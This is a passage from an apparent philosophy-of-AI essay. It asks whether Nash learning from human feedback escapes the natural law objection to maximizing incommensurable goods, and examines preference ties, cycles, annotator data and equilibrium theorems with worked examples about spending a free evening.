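An equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against every rival, which happens here only when p is 1, so the unpenalized equilibrium always tells the lie. The result would be the same if the lie won 51% of its comparisons with every honest response instead of 60%. Reward maximization would also choose the lie, since the lie would score highest, so NLHF performs the same as reward maximization on this test.

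The penalty gives limited protection. If the honest responses all tie with one another, the lie's win rate is 0.1 higher than theirs whatever the policy is, and training multiplies the lie's odds by exp(0.1/τ). At τ = 0.008, the penalty strength Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, that factor is about 268,000. If the reference policy produced the lie in 1% of its answers, the trained policy would produce it in more than 99.9%.

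For Finnis, the size of the majority is irrelevant, because a higher win rate cannot outweigh the reason against such an act.

Developers can remove forbidden responses before the game begins, as they can before reward maximization, but then the moral constraint comes entirely from that exclusion. Someone had to decide that the lie was wrong, using a standard that contradicts the preference data. Filtered NLHF may well be a better method than unfiltered RLHF, but the improvement would come from the filter.

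In NLHF, the exclusion also has to cover the rival policy. Suppose that of two honest responses, the advice to visit the neighbour beats the advice to study the language 55% of the time. The lie beats the visit advice 90% of the time, because it is a more attractive version of the same suggestion, and beats the language advice 60% of the time. If developers remove the lie for both players, the equilibrium always recommends the visit. If they remove it only for the model, the worst case for either honest response is that the rival tells the lie, against which the visit advice wins 10% of the time and the language advice wins 40%. The model would then always recommend the language, so a response it may never give would have determined which honest response it gives.

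Even a complete exclusion leaves the other claims untouched, because NLHF still selects among the permitted responses by win rate.

### Representation and grounding

So far the critic has shown that NLHF gives every policy a number and selects the policy with the highest one. Whether this is the kind of maximization Grisez objected to depends on Koons's distinction between representing choices as maximizing something and grounding them in a measure of value.

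A person's choices are representable in this way if we can assign numbers to the options so that the person always appears to choose the highest expected number. Decision theorists since Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage have defended this as a condition of coherence. Their Dutch book theorems show that a person whose choices fit no such assignment can accept a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. Grounding is the stronger claim that the numbers measure a value the options really have, and that choosing the higher number is what makes a choice rational. Koons finds little or no reason to believe this, and says decision theory does not support it. In his view, the Dutch book arguments show only that people need to adopt some permissible weighting, which new natural law theory already allows.

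Natural-law theory can accept that a person's choices can be represented as maximizing a number. Suppose the user visits the neighbour every week because she promised to. An observer could assign 1 to the visit and 0 to everything else, and her conduct would maximize that number, but she would still be acting on her promise. Grisez's dilemma applies to the stronger claim that an option is right because of the greater good it contains. So the fact that each policy has a worst-case win rate does not by itself show that NLHF falls under the objection.

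But an explicit training objective helps determine how the model behaves, whereas the observer's numbers only represent a choice the user has already made. Engineers write down the objective before training, every update depends on it, and a different objective can produce a different model. The finished model doesn't calculate win rates when it answers a question, but the objective still explains why training gave it the probabilities it draws from.

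With cyclic preferences, NLHF reverses the pattern that Koons describes, in which the user's choices can be represented as maximizing something but no measure of value grounds them. NLHF has an explicit criterion, yet no fixed set of scores for the responses can represent its selections. In the three-type example, the unpenalized equilibrium always recommends the visit when the only options are the visit and the language, the language when they are the language and the choir, and the choir when they are the choir and the visit. A policy's worst case also depends on what else is available. Always recommending the language has a worst case of 38.3% when the visit is an option and 50% when it is not. A real measure of the good in studying a language should not depend on whether the visit is an option.

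The worst-case win rate is therefore a cause of the model's advice, but it is a poor candidate for the measure of value that Grisez's dilemma requires. Finnis's account of law suggests that a procedure can rank options explicitly without claiming to measure their goodness. He describes legal reasoning as largely technical. Statutes and precedents rank the possible outcomes of a dispute as right or wrong according to what a community has authoritatively decided. A developer could similarly defend NLHF as a convention for choosing between acceptable responses.

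That defence needs a further argument, because in Finnis's view a community adopts law for a moral purpose, to live together in just and fair relationships. A developer would need a comparable purpose for ranking responses by win rate. She might appeal to fair procedure and say that users of a shared system should get answers that most people find acceptable. If she says instead that the winning response is better for the user because it wins, she is treating win rate as a measure of value, and the dilemma applies to her.

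The reasons claim applies in either case because it doesn't depend on a measure of value. NLHF makes an answer more likely because annotators chose it, regardless of why they chose it.

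## The case that the objection is too strong or wrongly aimed

Several natural law theorists reject the comparison claim itself, although they also oppose maximizing. Another criticism is that Grisez was describing people who deliberate, and a training run does not deliberate.

### How much incomparability the objection needs

Koons accepts the measurement claim, that goods have no cardinal measure, but rejects the comparison claim because he thinks some goods have an ordinal ranking. A cardinal measure would fix the size of the gaps between options, while an ordinal ranking gives only their order. Any measure provides a ranking, but not the reverse, so showing that goods have no ranking takes a stronger argument than showing that they have no measure.

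The case against consequentialism may need only the measurement claim. Koons points out that nearly every choice involves risk, so consequentialists have to multiply values by probabilities, which requires a cardinal measure. He adds that there are good reasons to reject consequentialism that don't depend on incomparability, such as John Rawls's point that persons are distinct from one another. The measurement claim also counts against reward maximization, which depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so refuting the comparison claim would not vindicate RLHF.

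Koons also distinguishes abstract comparisons, such as friendship against knowledge, from concrete ones, such as this visit against tonight's class. Following G. E. Moore, he holds that the importance of two values can depend on what else is present. One package of goods may therefore be better than another even if the values in them have no general ranking. The user could deny that friendship outranks knowledge and still judge that tonight she should visit the neighbour. Grisez's dilemma works only if concrete options are incomparable, but Koons objects that many of the school's arguments concern only the abstract categories.

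He holds that some options are comparable and others are not. To refute the new natural law position, he needs only a few clear comparisons between different goods.

### Free choice

The new natural law theorists reply that free choice requires concrete incomparability. Koons answers that their argument shows at most that options are incomparable when people choose freely. Robert Kane, a philosopher who also ties freedom to incomparability, thinks that only a few life-shaping choices are free and that most others follow from the character those choices formed. Koons admits that defenders of this view can no longer cite the everyday experience of choosing as evidence of freedom.

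Options may also seem incomparable only because the person choosing knows too little. The user may not know, for example, that her neighbour has spoken to nobody for a month. Koons accepts that a better-informed person would therefore have fewer free choices.

Risk also leaves room for free choice. Without a cardinal measure of how much better one outcome is than another, even a complete ranking would leave many risky choices open. Deciding when to stop deliberating is one of them, since further thought might always turn up something new. People could therefore choose freely all the time.

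Koons's last suggestion is that freedom lies in the thinking before a choice rather than in the choice itself. The user judges the visit better, but she could have focused on different features of the options and judged the class better. Someone who chooses wrongly is at fault if she could reasonably have been expected to notice what she overlooked. Grisez would probably object that this reduces wrongdoing to inattention, whereas people sometimes choose the worse option even when they see both clearly.

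Luban (1990), in *Incommensurable Values, Rational Choice, and Moral Absolutes*, replies to Finnis and takes a position close to Koons's. He agrees, for somewhat different reasons, that values are incommensurable, but denies that this always makes a choice undecidable.

### Comparisons people already make

Shea uses ordinary judgments to defend the limited claim that basic goods are comparable in some cases, other things being equal, and that some of these comparisons are objective. If someone with a sudden, life-threatening illness must choose between dinner with a friend and treatment in hospital, health seems obviously more important. Shea supports this judgment by noting that life is a precondition of every other good and that a friendship can survive a missed dinner.

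The hospital case is less decisive than it looks because new natural law theorists already let people prefer one good to another that causally depends on it, and the patient's future friendships depend on her survival. Another of Shea's examples avoids this problem. Reconciling with a former best friend contributes more to a person's well-being than reading the day's news, though neither depends on the other.

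Grisez, Boyle and Finnis say that morality sets some of these priorities among interests before anyone chooses, without making one good more valuable than another. Children, for example, should obey their parents' legitimate commands because survival depends on family solidarity. They also give religion a special role, because they think harmony with the source of value is at stake in every choice between right and wrong. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez says that nothing is more important for a Christian than unity with God's love, but he still denies a hierarchy among the basic goods, partly because all of them are essential.

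Shea replies that these priorities cover few of his examples. They also concern what morality requires, while his examples concern what is good for a person. He thinks natural law theorists should explain moral priorities by the goods at stake, because their theory derives moral reasons from goods.

Finnis's account of personal commitments fits more of the examples, since knowledge can matter more to a scholar because she has committed herself to it. But Shea observes that infants have no commitments, and people still judge that an infant's physical and cognitive development matters more than aesthetic experience. People also criticize others for committing themselves to the wrong priorities. Shea describes a workaholic who neglects his wife and children, and a fitness enthusiast who gives up all serious intellectual activity. A new natural law theorist could say that the workaholic treats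 his family unfairly. The fitness enthusiast is a harder case because he may wrong nobody, though Finnis could accuse him of an arbitrary preference among the basic goods.

Shea concedes that his argument has little force for readers who do not share his intuitions. But he doubts that natural law theorists can dismiss those intuitions, because their theory is supposed to agree with ordinary moral judgment.

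A critic in a 2024 exchange on the University at Buffalo's *Interdisciplinary Activities* page argues that if goods are incomparable, a 30-second chat in a coffee house is no worse than a lifelong friendship. He suggests that new natural law theorists should concede that goods are commensurable and say that the comparisons are too hard for people to make. This would preserve their practical caution but weaken Grisez's argument, because "greater good" would then have a meaning before anyone chose. A developer could also claim that thousands of annotators' judgments make the comparisons easier.

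### The golfer and the drowning child

R. George Wright, a legal scholar and critic of George, put the case of the child and the hour of golf to him. George thinks the golfer must save the child because the Golden Rule defeats the golfer's reason to go on playing. He denies that the reason is that life has greater value than play.

Shea agrees with the verdict but thinks the Golden Rule itself relies on a comparison. The golfer would want a stranger to give up a game to save his life because his life matters more than the game. If the child were safe and only wanted someone to swim with, the Golden Rule would no longer require the golfer to stop, because the child would have less to lose.

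Finnis accepts that applying the Golden Rule requires people to compare benefits and burdens, but replies that they do this through their feelings. The golfer knows which burdens he would find too great to accept, and it would be unfair for him to impose them on others. This works for a golfer with ordinary feelings, but one who cared more about his score than about his own life would seem to owe the child nothing, unless something other than his feelings could show that he was mistaken.

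The golfer is one case in Shea's wider argument about conflicting obligations. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house, and his wife calls to say that their son is badly injured. He should break the promise, and Shea thinks part of the reason is that his son's health matters more than the goods of helping with the move. Similarly, a surgeon may amputate a limb to save a life because the life is more important. Shea says that someone could explain these verdicts without comparing goods, but less well. His view doesn't support maximizing, though, because he insists that a comparison of goods is never enough by itself to decide what is right, since intentions and the nature of the act matter too.

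### The classical hierarchy

George objects that ranking life above play would either require people to give up golf and devote themselves to famine relief, or fail to tell them when life must come first. He asks defenders of such a hierarchy to explain how it guides choices in practice.

McInerny (2003), in *Hierarchy and Direction for Choice*, defends a hierarchy of goods from the classical side of natural-law theory. He agrees that the basic goods have no common measure and rejects "quasi-mathematical, maximizing strategies". He ranks a good above those that people pursue for its sake. In Aristotle's example, bridle-making serves riding, so riding is the higher good and riders' needs determine how a bridle-maker should work. McInerny holds that goods such as family life are valuable in themselves and also serve higher goods, in an order that ends in God.

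On this view the golfer may enjoy his game, much as a soldier on leave may rest without abandoning the army's purpose. When a fellow citizen's life is in danger, the private good must give way to the common good. McInerny denies that the highest goods should take up all of a person's time, because lower goods keep their own value and obligations.

This answers George's worry about fanaticism better than his request for guidance. People in distant famines are in danger too, and McInerny does not say how far the common good extends. The hierarchy also gives the user little help with her free evening, because the visit and the language class can both serve higher ends. Mather notes a further limit of ranking goods by category. Even if friendship outranked both knowledge and beauty, it wouldn't follow that a visit was better than an evening that offered both.

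Koons offers two ways to compare different goods. One is a hierarchy like McInerny's, which places intellectual life above sensory life and the good of a community above the corresponding good of an individual. The other requires less metaphysics. It compares how fully each good is present, so that a near-perfect instance of one good is better than a marginal instance of another, other things being equal. For example, a life with some excellence in it is better than a life of deliberate mediocrity. On this account, a deep friendship with the neighbour would be better than learning five words of Spanish, though a deep friendship and a real command of Spanish might still be incomparable.

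Koons leaves such comparisons to prudence, the practical wisdom people acquire through experience. He thinks no set of rules can replace it, so his criticism of the new natural law position does not imply that a formula could rank all of a user's options.

### Options on a par

In the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurability, Chang finds that many arguments for incomparability better support a broader idea of comparison. Besides better, worse and equal, there may be a fourth possible result, in which two options are on a par.

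Her 2002 article on parity argues for this in small steps. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless painter. Making the painter slightly more creative should not make the two incomparable, and the same holds for each further improvement. Enough improvements produce an artist as creative as Michelangelo, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even if neither was more creative and they were not exactly equal. The argument resembles the puzzle of removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time, so a critic can reasonably suspect that one of the steps fails.

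Philosophers disagree about what parity is. Mather describes options on a par as roughly equal, and says a lawmaker may then accept either. Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, thinks it is a mistake to talk of imprecise equality. He prefers "incomplete comparability" and argues that incommensurability often prevents people from giving competing values any determinate weight.

If parity exists, choices could be open in the way Grisez wants even when the options are comparable. The user could compare the visit with the class, find them on a par, and choose either without rejecting a greater good. An equilibrium method could leave the two unranked whether they were on a par or incomparable. But if they were on a par, a model could truthfully tell her that it had compared the two evenings and found neither better, which would be false if no comparison were possible.

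### What partial comparability asks of a training method

If Shea and Koons are right, an adviser should rank options where there is a real ranking and leave the others open. An adviser should always tell a user with symptoms of a life-threatening illness that she must go to hospital. If 95% of annotators prefer that advice to every alternative, both unpenalized NLHF and reward maximization always give it.

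Neither method leaves closer questions open. Suppose annotators prefer the visit to the language in 58% of comparisons, the language to the choir in 58%, and the visit to the choir in 66%. Both methods then always recommend the visit. The family of games that Shi and colleagues describe has room for a compromise. A developer could choose a payoff that counts any preference probability between 40% and 60% as one half and leaves the others unchanged. The visit then ties with the language, the language ties with the choir, and the visit still beats the choir. A policy that recommends the choir with probability q has this payoff against a rival that always recommends the visit:

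0.5 − 0.16q

An equilibrium policy must be preferred at least half the time against any alternative, so q, its probability of choosing the choir, must be zero. Any mixture of the visit and the language is an equilibrium. The method excludes the choir because another option clearly beats it, but it does not rank the visit against the language.

This is an illustration, and the limits of 40% and 60% are arbitrary. They also measure agreement among annotators rather than comparability. Annotators could agree about a matter of taste, or split evenly over a question that has an answer. Shea thinks people faced this kind of difficulty in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to compare health with work, schooling and worship and often could not easily tell which should come first.

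Partial comparability also affects how much preference cycles matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which each conflict of values has a true ranking, though no single value determines every ranking. Comparing options in pairs suits that view. But if annotators use the same standard for every pair, "better" is transitive, so three majorities in a cycle cannot all be right. A preference model that reproduces the cycle represents the annotators accurately, but at least one majority is mistaken or expressing a taste. Someone who accepts the classical hierarchy would therefore value NLHF's ability to represent cycles less than a new natural law theorist might.

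### Who maximizes

The comparison claim could be true and still have no bearing on a training method. Finnis distinguishes four kinds of order: the order people find in nature, and the orders they create in their reasoning, in their choices and actions, and in the things they make. He counts computer programmes, like boats and poems, among the things people make. But his argument against adding up goods concerns choices and actions, and he exempts the technical task of finding "the most efficient means to a single limited goal".

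The training procedure is something people make. It changes a model's parameters according to a rule, and no option gives it a reason to act. Grisez says an instruction to maximize is useless to a person who already sees which option is best, but a program can't see this and just carries out the instruction. His dilemma therefore does not apply to the procedure, whether it maximizes a reward or seeks an equilibrium. This defends both methods equally. If reward maximization never violated a rule meant for people making choices, complying with that rule is not an advantage of NLHF.

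The trained model is different because it gives advice. It draws each response from probabilities learned in training, and it need not add up goods to do so. But some models write out their reasoning first, and one might recommend the visit because it would produce the greatest total good. Grisez would reject that argument whether or not the model had deliberated as a person does, and the user might adopt it as her own. Either reward training or NLHF could produce a model that argues this way, or one that explains that neither evening is better.

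The objection applies most clearly to the designers, because they deliberate about whose judgments to collect, what question to ask, which objective to use and whether to release the result. A designer who says that releasing the model will do the most good overall makes the kind of claim Grisez attacks, however she trained it.

### Whether advising is a technical task

Finnis's exemption would cover the designers' work if building a general adviser were a technical task. He defines a technical task as one whose goal is a definite state of affairs that people can bring about by arranging means efficiently. Many narrower systems have such a goal. A route planner is built to find the shortest journey, and a transcription program is built to write down the words someone spoke.

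Raising a model's win rate is also a definite goal, so searching for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate is technical. Giving good advice is less technical because it serves goods such as friendship and knowledge, which Finnis says people can share in without ever exhausting. The justice that law serves is also inexhaustible, so lawyers cannot defend a bad legal system by saying that it settles every dispute.

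McInerny's bridle-maker example helps show how far the exemption extends. Riders' needs determine which bridles are worth making, but outside purposes do not govern every activity in the same way. Following Aquinas, McInerny says that politics may decide whether people study geometry, but not how a geometer draws conclusions from premises. Similarly, the purpose of advising people should determine which objective developers choose and whether they use it, while the proof that an algorithm converges depends only on mathematics. Someone who raises the natural law objection can accept all the theorems about NLHF and still ask whether win rate is a suitable objective for an adviser.

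Whether the objection applies may depend on the request. If a user asks when the last bus leaves, there is a correct answer, and training can reward it. If she says she has to pass a Spanish exam, she has given the model a definite goal, and it can look for the most efficient way to reach that goal, within moral limits. If she asks only how to spend a free evening, she has given it no such goal. The definite goal in that case is the developer's aim of producing a response that people prefer, and Finnis's exemption for definite goals does not show that the preferred response is the best advice for her.

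## What the comparisons can record and what the equilibrium selects

A developer using NLHF to build a good adviser still has to work from annotators' comparisons, so whether the method answers the natural law objection depends partly on what a comparison can record. It also depends on how the equilibrium handles pairs on which annotators split almost evenly, where any ranking is most open to doubt.

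### Four meanings of one half

The two probabilities that a preference model gives for a pair must sum to 1, so the model has no entry for the judgment that neither response is better. If all the annotators thought the visit and the language class incomparable, one half each would be the obvious way to fill in the numbers. But a value of one half has at least three other possible causes:

| Cause | Example | What a good adviser might do |
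|---|---|---|
| Equality | Two responses recommend the same class in different words | Give either one |
| Ignorance | Annotators don't know whether the neighbour wants visitors | Tell the user to find out |
| Division | Half the annotators firmly prefer the visit and half the class | Ask the user what she cares about |
| Incomparability | Each annotator thinks neither evening offers more good | Describe both and leave the choice to her |

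The equilibrium depends only on the number, so it is the same in all four cases, although the best advice is not.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, similarly distinguish conflict among objectives, disagreement among the people a decision affects, and missing information. They argue that current training and evaluation compress all three into a single answer. As an illustration, they collected 364 responses from four models to 91 synthetic prompts of these kinds. Only 13.7% of the responses recognized the difficulty and handled it suitably, or 27.2% counting partial successes. They built the prompts to expose the problem, so these figures don't show how often it arises in ordinary use.

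More flexible preference models have the same gap. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which can represent cyclic preferences. The model gives each ordered pair of responses a score, and reversing the pair reverses the sign, so s(A, B) = −s(B, A). Only a score of zero favours neither response, and zero has the same four possible meanings.

Together, the three comparisons in the small-improvement example can distinguish incomparable options from equal ones, but they cannot distinguish incomparability from disagreement among annotators. Suppose half the annotators rank the course with free books first, the plain course second and the visit last. The other half rank the visit first, then the course with books, then the plain course. Everyone prefers the course with books to the plain one, and the visit splits evenly with both. The test treats this pattern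 as a sign of incomparability, even though every annotator has a complete ranking. An equilibrium that leaves the visit and the course with books unranked may therefore reflect disagreement between two groups that each have a clear preference.

### Assuming ties away

The main theorems about NLHF's equilibria exclude exact ties. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) assumes for much of its analysis that no two responses split annotators exactly in half, and Shi and colleagues assume this throughout. Both papers defend the assumption.

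Their first defence is that an odd number of annotators cannot tie. This is true if every annotator has to pick a side, but then the majority may not reflect any preference. Suppose 101 annotators all find the visit and the class incomparable, and each picks by tossing a coin. One of the two is certain to win, on average with about 54% of the votes, and the unpenalized equilibrium would then always recommend it.

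The second defence, in the words of Shi and colleagues, is that a tie can "always be resolved through a more precise comparison". That is reasonable for two planks that look the same length, because a finer ruler will show which is longer. New natural law theorists deny that basic goods can be measured against each other in this way. On their view, the user could learn everything about the class and the neighbour and still find neither evening better. Chang would also reject the claim for options on a par. Koons and Shea could accept it for some pairs but not for all.

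The claim is easier to defend if it is about people instead of goods. In a large population, the share who prefer the visit is unlikely to be exactly 50%, and asking more people would show which side of 50% it falls on. But this establishes only which evening is more popular. New natural law theorists can accept that and still deny that the more popular evening offers more good.

Liu and colleagues also assume that each annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses, because they think it is impossible to align a model with a person whose preferences are cyclic. This excludes annotators who find two responses incomparable or equal. Under their assumptions, every cycle comes from disagreement between annotators.

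### Whether a choice was hard

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that even better data on choices could never be enough to identify a hard choice, by which it means a choice between incomparable options. Its example of the traveller who picked Lisbon was meant to show this. The essay holds that recognizing a hard choice takes conceptual and normative reflection, which behaviour does not reveal.

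The essay applies the same reasoning to a model's probabilities. An even spread over two options can result from a hard choice, from uncertainty, or from the options being equal. So if an NLHF policy recommends the visit and the class equally often, the even split is not evidence that training has found two incomparable goods.

Developers could instead ask annotators to say when neither response is better. According to the essay, this probably would not work on a large scale, because annotators would have to distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work. A small group of trained experts could perhaps do it, but they would not represent the wider population.

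*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives a more hopeful answer. It models a single person as having several priorities, each with its own complete ranking of the options. The person is in conflict if some priorities strongly favour one option and others strongly favour the other, as in the paper's example of choosing between saving one's mother and saving a thousand strangers. The person is indifferent if no priority gives much reason for either option, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are the special case in which indecision is only noise between two decisive answers.

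They then simulate what happens when people in conflict have to answer anyway. A person might choose at random, always lean the same way, or let one priority decide. The learner, which does not account for these behaviors, becomes much less accurate by some measures and slightly less by others. Letting people report indecision considerably reduces the number of questions the learner needs, even if a single label covers both conflict and indifference.

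That last result partly answers the worry about training annotators, because people would need only to say that they were undecided. But the label would then no longer separate the two states, as the comparison claim requires. The user may also feel torn between the hospital and dinner with a friend even though the hospital is clearly better, so feeling conflicted does not imply that the options are incomparable. Flanigan and Si give some evidence that people can supply richer answers, but the gains in learning speed come from simulations.

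### Ties and abstentions in existing data

Many datasets record ties. *TODO* (2024) found them in 29.4% of a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. In UltraFeedback, a dataset that language models scored, 17.0% of pairs had identical quality scores. Yet *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which extends the Bradley–Terry model to include ties, lists its lack of human-annotated data with ties as a limitation and says that such data are expensive to collect.

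*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what users mean by a draw. It uses three arena datasets of about 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons. Draws made up 30–40% of each. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions of later results, including draws, 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms. Two models with similar ratings were hardly more likely to draw than two with very different ratings.

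The type of question mattered more. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, probably because both models gave the same correct answer. On the most subjective questions, users were more likely to pick a winner.

If users called a draw whenever they found two responses incomparable, there should be more draws on subjective questions, such as how to spend a free evening. The opposite result suggests that users call most draws because they find the responses equal. It does not refute the comparison claim, because users may choose between incomparable options by feeling, as new natural law theorists allow, and a preference for one response's style is weak evidence about the goods it recommends.

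Language model judges call fewer ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 labelled only 4.25% of single-turn questions as ties, even though the label also covered pairs in which both responses were poor. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives preferences from a judge's probabilities and reports that they almost never equal exactly one half, so it uses thresholds to define ties. A preference model built from such a judge will have few exact ties, whatever the options are like.

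The available labels often give judges no way to record incomparability. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines judges on the benchmark Arena-Hard, who can call either response slightly or significantly better. The only other label is "Tie, relatively the same", which describes equality. A judge who thought the visit and the class were good in entirely different ways would have no accurate label to choose.

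*Mind the Gap* (2026) comes closer to what the comparison claim requires. It gave language models moral dilemmas with two possible actions and let them answer "Equal" or "Depends" instead of choosing. "Depends" covers both missing information and an inability to decide, but it is at least separate from equality. The paper reports how often models gave these neutral answers but excludes them when ranking the models' values. Bao and colleagues describe a similar loss in training data, where developers filter out examples on which annotators disagree, which are the cases most likely to show a conflict of values.

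How developers treat neutral answers can change the result. Suppose that of 100 annotators, six prefer the visit, four prefer the class and 90 say that neither is better. Counting each neutral answer as half a vote for each side gives the visit a win rate of 51%. Dropping the neutral answers leaves only ten annotators and gives the visit a win rate of 60%. Neither figure shows that nine in ten annotators refused to rank the options.

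### What the theorems say about the equilibrium

The theorems in this literature apply to the game without its penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a single response is an equilibrium exactly when it is a Condorcet winner, and that it is then the only equilibrium. The winner gets all the probability for the same reason the highest-scoring response did under Bradley–Terry.

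The size of the majorities makes no difference. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. Suppose the first three recommend the visit, the language and the choir, and the fourth tells the user to do whatever she feels like. The equilibrium always gives the fourth response, although nearly half the annotators preferred each of the specific recommendations to it.

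If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, the equilibrium must be a mixture of at least three responses. With only two, one would beat the other, and a rival who always gave the stronger one would win more than half the time. The no-tie assumption therefore rules out the outcome of the small-improvement example, where the equilibrium left exactly two options unranked, the visit and the course with free books.

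Liu and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium policy never gives a response from outside the Smith set, which is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group. If a policy sometimes did, a rival could copy it but give only the responses inside the set. The rival would tie with the policy when the policy stayed inside the set and have the advantage when the policy went outside it. Some members of the Smith set may still get no probability. In one example with four responses in a cycle, the only equilibrium assigns probability one third to each of three responses and zero to the fourth.

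Shi and colleagues extend these results to the family of payoffs that includes both NLHF and reward maximization. A payoff always selects a Condorcet winner if and only if every probability below one half gives a lower payoff than one half does, and every probability above one half gives at least as high a payoff as one half does. The compromise suggested earlier, which counts any probability between 40% and 60% as a tie, violates the first condition. In that example, the visit was the Condorcet winner, but the compromise allowed a mixture of the visit and the language. Leaving close pairs unranked therefore means giving up Condorcet consistency, which Shi and colleagues consider desirable.

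The last theorem concerns a stricter idea of diversity called preference matching, which Shi and colleagues take from Xiao and colleagues. If 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% the other, Xiao and colleagues want the policy to give the two responses 51% and 49% of the time, rather than ignore the minority. With more than two responses and Bradley–Terry scores, each response's share should be proportional to exp(r), where r is its score.

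Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff meeting three conditions can make the target policy the only equilibrium for every possible target. The payoff for any two different responses must be a smooth function of the ratio between their target shares, since comparisons reveal only that ratio. The function must be the same however many responses there are, and every response must get the same fixed payoff against itself. Payoffs that depend on the number of responses can succeed, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

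On this measure of diversity, reward maximization with the right penalty can match preferences, which the unpenalized game cannot do. When τ is 1 and the reference shares are equal, as in the first example of training, the RLHF solution is proportional to exp(r).

However, a new natural law theorist would have little reason to want preference matching. A policy that recommends the visit 51% of the time because 51% of annotators prefer it represents the annotators accurately, but if the visit and the class are incomparable, nothing about friendship or knowledge makes 51% the right share. The impossibility theorem counts against NLHF as a way of representing disagreement, but has less bearing on whether the method respects plural goods.

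### From 50% to 51%

Take the small-improvement example again, but let one annotator in a hundred change sides, so that the course with books beats the visit 51% of the time. It still beats the plain course 90% of the time. Consider a policy that recommends the plain course with probability q and the visit with probability b. Against a rival that always recommends the course with books, its win rate is

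0.5 − 0.4q − 0.01b

An equilibrium policy has to win at least half the time, so both q and b must be zero. Always recommending the course with books is now the only equilibrium. At 50% the method allowed any mixture of the course with books and the visit, and a change of one percentage point removes the visit completely.

If the visit instead wins 51% of the comparisons, the policy never recommends the course with books. It must recommend the visit at least 97.6% of the time. Oddly, it can recommend the plain course the rest of the time, which still ties with the visit.

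The penalty softens this jump. The fixed-point equation makes each response's share proportional to its reference share multiplied by exp(win rate/τ). Suppose there are only two options, A and B, where A beats B with probability p and the policy gives A with probability a. Their win rates against the policy are

A: 0.5a + p(1 − a)

B: (1 − p)a + 0.5(1 − a)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves p − 1/2, whatever a is. The odds of A against B are therefore

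odds = reference odds × exp((p − 1/2)/τ)

With an even reference policy, A's share of the recommendations is as follows:

| Share of comparisons that A wins | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 73% |
| 55% | 55% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 60% | 60% | 73% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 83% | 98% | nearly 100% |

At τ = 0.25, the policy nearly matches the annotators' preferences when they are fairly evenly divided. At τ = 0.01, close to the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, a 51% majority gets almost three-quarters of the recommendations and a 60% majority gets nearly all of them. In the example of the 100 annotators, counting the 90 neutral answers as half-votes would give the visit 73% of the recommendations, while dropping them would give it over 99.99%.

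The rule also explains why the same penalty restrained NLHF more than RLHF in the earlier comparison. In RLHF, the exponent contains the difference between two scores, which under Bradley–Terry is log(p/(1 − p)). When p is near one half, this is about four times p − 1/2. For nearly even pairs, NLHF therefore behaves much like RLHF with a penalty four times as strong, and a developer could get the same caution from RLHF by raising τ.

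If p is exactly one half, the exponential is 1 and the policy keeps the reference odds at any penalty strength. Developers could hardly rely on this behaviour, which made NLHF look promising for incomparable options. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 independent comparisons of the same pair. At τ = 0.01, an error of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Even if all possible annotators were split evenly between the visit and the class, the trained model would probably favour one of them because of sampling error or a flaw in the preference model.

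### How often preferences cycle

Without ties, a mixed equilibrium is possible only if some responses form a cycle. If three annotators rank the three evenings independently and all six rankings are equally likely, 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. For a large population, Liu and colleagues sampled different ways of dividing people among the six rankings and found that about 6% produced a cycle.

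Liu and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of annotators, three or more, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero more slowly. With three annotators, it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, so going from 100 responses to 10,000 makes a winner about ten times less likely. They conclude that NLHF will usually produce a mixture, since a language model can give an almost unlimited number of responses.

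This result depends on the model of the annotators. Each annotator ranks the responses by repeatedly drawing from those that remain, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. Across an unlimited population, one response therefore beats another with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which never produces a cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because the panel stays the same size while the number of responses grows.

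For example, suppose one response has a weight of 19 and every other response has a weight of 1. In the whole population, the first response beats each of the others 95% of the time. A majority of a panel of three would prefer any particular rival about 0.7% of the time, so among many thousands of rivals it would probably prefer at least one. The first response would then not be the panel's Condorcet winner, even though it is by far the most popular in the population. A preference model that generalizes well from many annotators might correctly ignore these chance results, in which case mixtures would be less common than the theorem suggests.

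Most recent measurements concern language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, found that GPT-4o's judgments violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models on questions from Quora and found that the more capable ones had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67).

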